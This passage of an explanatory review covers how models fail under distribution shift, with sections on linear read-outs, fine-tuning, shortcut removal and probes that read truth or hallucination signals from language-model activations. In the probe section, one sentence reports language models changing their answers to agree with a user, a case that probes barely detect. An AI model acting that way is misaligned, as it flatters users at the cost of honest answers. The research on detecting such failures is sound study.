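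This argument limits what the line can prove about shortcuts, but the benchmarks are still relevant. A new camera location or a later year is a real shift, and if the shortcuts still work after it, the more accurate model is still the better choice. Choosing a model therefore depends on whether the links between shortcuts and labels will hold where someone plans to use it.

An average can also hide a group of cases on which more accurate models do worse. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 new photographs are ordinary and 300 show animals in unusual places. Model A gets 70% of the ordinary ones and 50% of the unusual ones right, or 64% overall. Model B, which relies more on backgrounds, gets 90% of the ordinary ones but only 40% of the unusual ones right, or 75% overall.

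In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched for such groups in widely used benchmarks. They used thousands of trained models to look for new cases that the models most accurate on the old cases got wrong, as MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* describes. They found groups in which models with higher accuracy on the old cases had lower accuracy on the new ones, and some of these groups made up more than half of the new cases. Such a search will always turn up some cases by chance, since even the best models make errors that weaker ones happen to avoid. But chance is unlikely to explain all of the groups, given their size and the recognisable features their members shared.

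A user usually has no labels for the new cases, and so can't check directly whether the line holds. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, proposed a substitute that needs only the models' predictions. When accuracies follow a line, the rate at which pairs of models agree tends to follow one too. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, tested this and nine other methods on 29 shifted datasets with 1,444 models. On the rebuilt ImageNet, the ranking based on agreement had a correlation of 0.996 with the true ranking. The method failed on two sets of medical images, where a wrong choice could do the most harm, with correlations of −0.64 on Camelyon17 and −0.53 on chest X-rays from the group of patients on which models do worst.

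### Tables of records

Most of this evidence comes from images, while many of the predictions people rely on use tables of records about patients, borrowers or students. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) studied such data in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, using 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks from fields such as finance, education, public policy and health care. In each task, the new cases differed from the old ones. Accuracy on old and new cases again followed a linear trend. Methods designed for robustness reduced the drop in accuracy but also lowered accuracy on old cases. The size of the drop was strongly related to changes in how common the outcome was.

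This agrees with the intensive-care records, where gradient boosting kept its lead over logistic regression in new hospitals, but not with the colon and lung cancer records, where it lost that lead as its training data aged. Even with a linear trend across many models and tasks, two models can swap ranks, especially when their old scores are close.

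## Simple read-outs on large pretrained models

Many current predictors have a complex part and a simple part. A large pretrained network turns each input into a list of numbers, its features, and a small linear rule, the read-out, turns the features into an answer:

$$f(x) = v^\top g(x).$$

Here $g$ is the network and $v$ holds one weight per feature. One version of CLIP, an image network trained on captioned web pictures, produces 512 features, so a read-out that separates two classes needs only 513 parameters, including a constant. For a new task, an engineer can fit the read-out alone or adjust the whole network with it, which is called full fine-tuning. Both start from the same pretrained network, so comparing them isolates the effect of adapting more parameters.

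The read-out is simple only in the language of the features. As a function of the pixels, it is as complex as the network.

### Ten shifts and three ways to adapt

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compares these options on ten shifts. In one, the model was trained on sketches and tested on photographs and paintings. In another, it was trained on satellite images of North America and tested on images of Africa and Europe. The paper also tests fitting the read-out first and then fine-tuning the whole network from there. The table gives average accuracies.

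| | Old distribution | New distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Read-out only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Read-out first, then full fine-tuning | **85.7%** | **68.9%** |

The read-out alone beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifts. The two exceptions were the rebuilt versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which closely resemble the originals. On the rebuilt CIFAR-10, full fine-tuning scored 92.3% and the read-out 82.7%.

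The read-out had its largest lead over the fine-tuned network on new distributions, 79.7% to 55.5%, when both were trained on sketches. It also did better on held-out sketches, perhaps because the training set had only about 20,000 images, so some of that lead may reflect ordinary overfitting by the fine-tuned network. Without this test, the read-out's average lead on new distributions falls from 6.9 points to 5.0.

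### How fine-tuning distorts features

Full fine-tuning usually starts with a random or zero read-out, so the first predictions are poor. Training then corrects the read-out and the features at the same time, but it corrects the features only along directions where the training inputs vary.

In a numerical version of Kumar and colleagues' two-input example, suppose the true outcome is $2x_1 + 2x_2$ and pretraining has produced the perfect feature, $x_1 + x_2$. The read-out then needs only one weight, which should be 2. All the training cases have $x_2 = 0$.

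Fitting only the read-out gives a weight of 2, so the prediction is $2x_1 + 2x_2$. This is correct for every input, even though $x_2$ never varied in training.

Full fine-tuning adjusts all three parameters of $v(b_1x_1 + b_2x_2)$, starting from $v = 0$ and $b_1 = b_2 = 1$. Each correction to $b_2$ is proportional to $x_2$, which is always zero in training, so $b_2$ stays at 1. $v$ and $b_1$ grow until their product is 2. With small training steps, $v^2$ and $b_1^2$ increase by equal amounts, so training ends at about $v = 1.25$ and $b_1 = 1.6$. The resulting prediction, $2x_1 + 1.25x_2$, is still perfect on the training distribution, but for a new case with $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$ it gives 1.25 instead of 2.

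If the read-out is fitted first, $v$ is already 2 when fine-tuning begins. There is no error left to correct, so $b_1$ stays at 1 and the feature does not change.

Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this result for linear networks tested on inputs outside the span of the training data. With perfect features, training only the read-out gives no error on the new cases, while fine-tuning gives some error at every stage of training, so stopping early can't eliminate it. The read-out also did better in their experiments, averaging 67.1% accuracy against 61.3% for fine-tuning, even when they used the new test data to choose the stopping point and step size.

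Direct evidence of distortion in real networks is weaker. In an animal-recognition task, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar kinds of animal by 0.0188 on average and those of unfamiliar kinds by 0.0167, a much smaller contrast than in the example. Fitting the read-out before fine-tuning reduced these movements to 0.0011 and 0.0009.

The result also depends on good features, because a read-out can only reweight the features it receives, while fine-tuning can improve them. When Kumar and colleagues used a weaker pretrained network for the animals, full fine-tuning scored 71% on the unfamiliar kinds and the read-out scored 66%.

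### Making the whole network simpler

Another option is to fine-tune the whole network while pushing it toward simpler functions. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, did this with three CLIP networks. They rounded off the sharp corner in each ReLU of two ResNets, and scaled down the weights in the normalisation layers of a vision transformer. They measured simplicity bias by how strongly a network's output responds to coarse patterns in a picture relative to fine detail. For the smaller ResNet, this ratio rose from 1.6 to 2.4 as the ReLUs became smoother.

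The table compares the default setting with a stronger simplicity bias. The CIFAR-10 figures are accuracies, and the wildlife figures are F1 scores, which reflect both missed and false identifications.

| | Old distribution | New distribution |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 96.0 → 96.7 | 90.2 → 92.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-101 | 96.9 → 97.0 | 91.6 → 92.3 |
| CIFAR-10, transformer | 98.1 → 98.0 | 93.9 → 94.7 |
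| Wildlife, ResNet-50 | 42.5 → 46.2 | 27.4 → 27.0 |
| Wildlife, ResNet-101 | 44.4 → 48.0 | 27.5 → 30.9 |
| Wildlife, transformer | 45.8 → 44.3 | 24.7 → 26.6 |

Chang and colleagues report that a stronger bias can improve performance on both old and new data, raising the average score by up to 9.9% for wildlife and 1.4% for CIFAR-10. But those averages combine old and new data, and ResNet-50's wildlife gain came entirely from old data. The transformer's best wildlife average came from a weaker bias, which raised its scores to 46.9 on old data and 26.6 on new data. Its score on new data rose by about the same amount with a stronger bias as with a weaker one, so that gain is poor evidence that simplicity helps.

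They also chose the best settings by their test scores, which makes small gains look more reliable than they are. The smoother networks were easier to fool deliberately. Under one standard attack, which makes small changes to a picture to cause an error, ResNet-50's accuracy was 41% at the default setting and 27% at the setting that was best for CIFAR-10.

### Shortcuts in the last layer

Fitting a new read-out can also help after a network has learned a shortcut. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained networks in the ordinary way, then replaced the last layer with one fitted to a small held-out set. Every group was equally common in that set, so the shortcut no longer predicted the label. They tested this on the birds and portraits described earlier and on two text tasks: judging whether one sentence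 contradicts or follows from another, where words such as "never" are a shortcut, and detecting toxic comments, where the mention of a religion or other identity is a shortcut.

| | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Birds (Waterbirds) | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| Portraits (CelebA) | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| Sentence pairs | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
| Online comments | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

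The results for the worst group are similar to those of Sagawa and colleagues' method, which trains the whole network on whichever group is doing worst. Their method requires group labels for every training case, while the new last layer requires them only for the held-out set.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested where the reliance on backgrounds arises by replacing the backgrounds in the bird test with plain grey. This raised one network's worst-group accuracy from 73.8% to 93.7%. For a network trained without any birds on the wrong background, accuracy rose from 38.4% to 94.0%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on pictures with grey backgrounds. The networks had therefore learned to recognise the birds, but their last layer gave too much weight to the background.

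Pretraining on ImageNet may have supplied the bird features. But Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar result in networks trained from scratch on joined pictures like those of Shah and colleagues, in which a simple digit sits above a harder image. When the digit matched the label in 99% of cases, a linear read-out recovered the harder image's class almost as well as a network trained on that image alone. So the 1% of exceptions were enough for the network to learn the harder feature, even where its last layer made little use of it. When the digit always matched the label and the harder image was a photograph, the read-out recovered the class much less well.

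Retraining the last layer has less effect on some other biases. When an object's shape and texture conflict, a standard ImageNet network classifies it by shape in 21% of cases. Retraining the last layer on pictures with altered textures raised this to 34%, while training the whole network on them raised it to 81%. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) tested last-layer retraining on medical data and concluded that it can improve accuracy on the worst group but remains susceptible to shortcuts.

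### Removing a shortcut before fitting

Without balanced data, a linear read-out uses shortcuts as readily as a deep network does, even when its features come from a broadly pretrained model. In *GRIT*, Bai, Currie and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear read-out to CLIP's features for the coloured digits. It scored 17.0% once the colours were reversed, close to the 17.1% scored by the small network that Arjovsky and colleagues trained from scratch. On Waterbirds, the read-out scored 52.7% in its worst group.

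Their remedy uses pairs of pictures that differ only in something that should not matter, such as the same bird over water and over land. For each pair, they subtract one list of features from the other. They then find the $r$ perpendicular directions $u_1, \dots, u_r$ along which these differences are largest, and remove them from every picture's features $z$ before fitting the read-out:

$$z' = z - \sum_{a=1}^{r} (u_a^\top z)\,u_a.$$

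For example, if a bird's features are (4, 2) over water and (1, 2) over land, the difference is (3, 0), and the method deletes the first feature. The read-out then can't use that feature, however well it predicts the label in training. In Lukas's terms, deleting a feature is a fence. Bai and colleagues also tried a leash, which penalizes the read-out for giving the two pictures in a pair different scores.

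| | Coloured digits, colours reversed | Waterbirds, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary read-out | 17.0% | 52.7% |
| Penalty on different scores | 57.2% | 66.8% |
| Directions removed | **67.9%** | **70.1%** |

About 250 pairs were enough for each task, but someone had to know which variation to remove. In a third dataset, both the background and a nearby object were shortcuts for the type of car, and the ordinary read-out had an accuracy of 20.4% in its worst group. Worst-group accuracy rose to 56.7% with 256 pairs that varied only the background, to 43.8% with 256 pairs that varied only the object, and to 71.9% with 256 pairs split evenly between the two. On pictures where the object was misleading, removing only the background directions lowered accuracy from 76.0% to 68.4%, probably because the read-out then depended more on the object.

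### Reading truth from a language model

Researchers can use the same arrangement with language models. As a model processes a text, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word. Researchers can fit a small classifier, or probe, that predicts from these numbers whether a statement is true.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, fitted linear probes to three sizes of LLaMA-2 using simple true and false statements. In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers were more than 95% accurate on statements about the meaning of Spanish words. Probes fitted to the larger models also transferred better than those fitted to the smallest one.

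Training on statements together with their opposites also helped. "Paris is in France" is true, and it is also likely because "Paris" and "France" are closely associated. "Paris is not in France" contains the same association but is false. A probe trained only on the first kind of sentence can detect association instead of truth, but association no longer predicts truth once the second kind is added.

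*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests a reason why a linear probe for truth can work. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, so a model that separates true from false can better predict the text that follows. A one-layer model trained on such data first memorised individual facts and later learned a linear separation.

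Later studies found tighter limits on transfer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, fitted a linear probe at each of the 32 layers of a Llama model. From layer 4 onwards, probes trained on plain statements about cities were nearly perfect on held-out statements of the same kind. But on negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 ranked false statements above true ones almost every time, with an AUROC near 0. Probes from the middle layers worked well on both kinds. Since every probe had the same form, only the features it read differed between layers. Truth was also harder to read when the model had to count or calculate to check a statement.

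In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested linear probes on five kinds of truth, including logical, fictional and ethical, in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Probes trained on one kind transferred well to the others, but did little better than chance (an AUROC of about 0.55) on answers that the model had changed to agree with a user. A linear probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on all of them, so the features contained a common signal that training on one kind had not been enough to find.

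*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, a 2025 paper, reported that probes generally fail on new tasks and that the directions they read are mostly close to perpendicular. Ying and colleagues found that the ordinary angle between two probes is a poor guide to transfer, because activations hardly vary in most directions. When they weighted each direction by how much the test activations vary along it, the similarity of two probes accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary angle. The weighted similarity can explain transfer after the fact but can't predict it for unlabelled data, because the second probe has to be trained on labelled examples of the new kind of statement.

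### Linear or flexible probes

Researchers disagree about whether a more flexible probe extracts more information from a model. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, looked for signs of false answers in three models with about 7 billion parameters. Logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.952 and matched or beat twelve more complex probes. When they removed the single direction that separates the average true case from the average false case, detection fell to chance. They limit these claims to controlled pairs of examples.

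*Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (Bhandari, M R and colleagues, 2026) found that flexible probes did better than linear ones on new question sets. The researchers had three small language models answer trivia questions, then added the word "True" or "False" after each answer. They trained probes on one question set, TriviaQA, to tell whether the added word was right, and tested them on two others. The table compares the AUROC of a small neural network with that of the linear probe that did best on TriviaQA.

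| Language model | Probe | TriviaQA | HaluEval (new) | PopQA (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | Linear | 0.711 | 0.703 | 0.558 |
| | Flexible | **0.759** | **0.745** | **0.653** |
| Llama, 3 billion | Linear | 0.610 | 0.630 | 0.661 |
| | Flexible | **0.687** | **0.710** | **0.678** |
| Qwen, 3 billion | Linear | 0.632 | 0.643 | **0.595** |
| | Flexible | **0.732** | **0.678** | 0.573 |

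A simpler probe beat the flexible one only on PopQA with Qwen. The best probe there was the simplest, which compares the average activations of the two classes and scored 0.672. But it scored only 0.541 on TriviaQA's validation questions, so nobody choosing a probe by its score on those questions would have picked it.

Part of the linear probes' disadvantage came from too little data. The linear probe in the table corrects for correlations among the activations, which requires estimating 4.7 million numbers for Llama. Fitting it to 1.2 million examples instead of 20,000 closed 41% of the gap to the flexible probe on TriviaQA.

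The task also favours flexible probes. If "True" and a correct answer each count as +1, and "False" and a wrong answer as −1, the probe's target is the product of the two. This is the same interaction as $x_1x_2$ in the experiments of Abbe and colleagues. A linear probe can read the product only if the language model has already computed it, while a neural-network probe can compute it from the two factors.

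Bhandari and colleagues chose this design to block shortcuts such as answer length, which alone doesn't predict the target. But a flexible probe could still use length by multiplying it by the added word. If short answers are more often correct, "True" is more likely to be right after a short answer. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that their flexible probes might work this way, so the table doesn't show whether these probes extract more information about truth or only combine the same information differently.

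The design did help with transfer. The same kind of neural network, trained on Gemma to label answers directly as correct or wrong, scored slightly higher on TriviaQA (0.769) but lower on the new sets (0.654 and 0.541). The comparison isn't exact, because the two versions read the activations at different words.

Simplifying the features weakened the flexible probe much more on PopQA, which asks about more obscure subjects, than on TriviaQA. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions. When Bhandari and colleagues kept only the 64 directions that captured most of the activations on TriviaQA, the probe retained 85% of its lead over chance on TriviaQA, 95% on HaluEval and 56% on PopQA.
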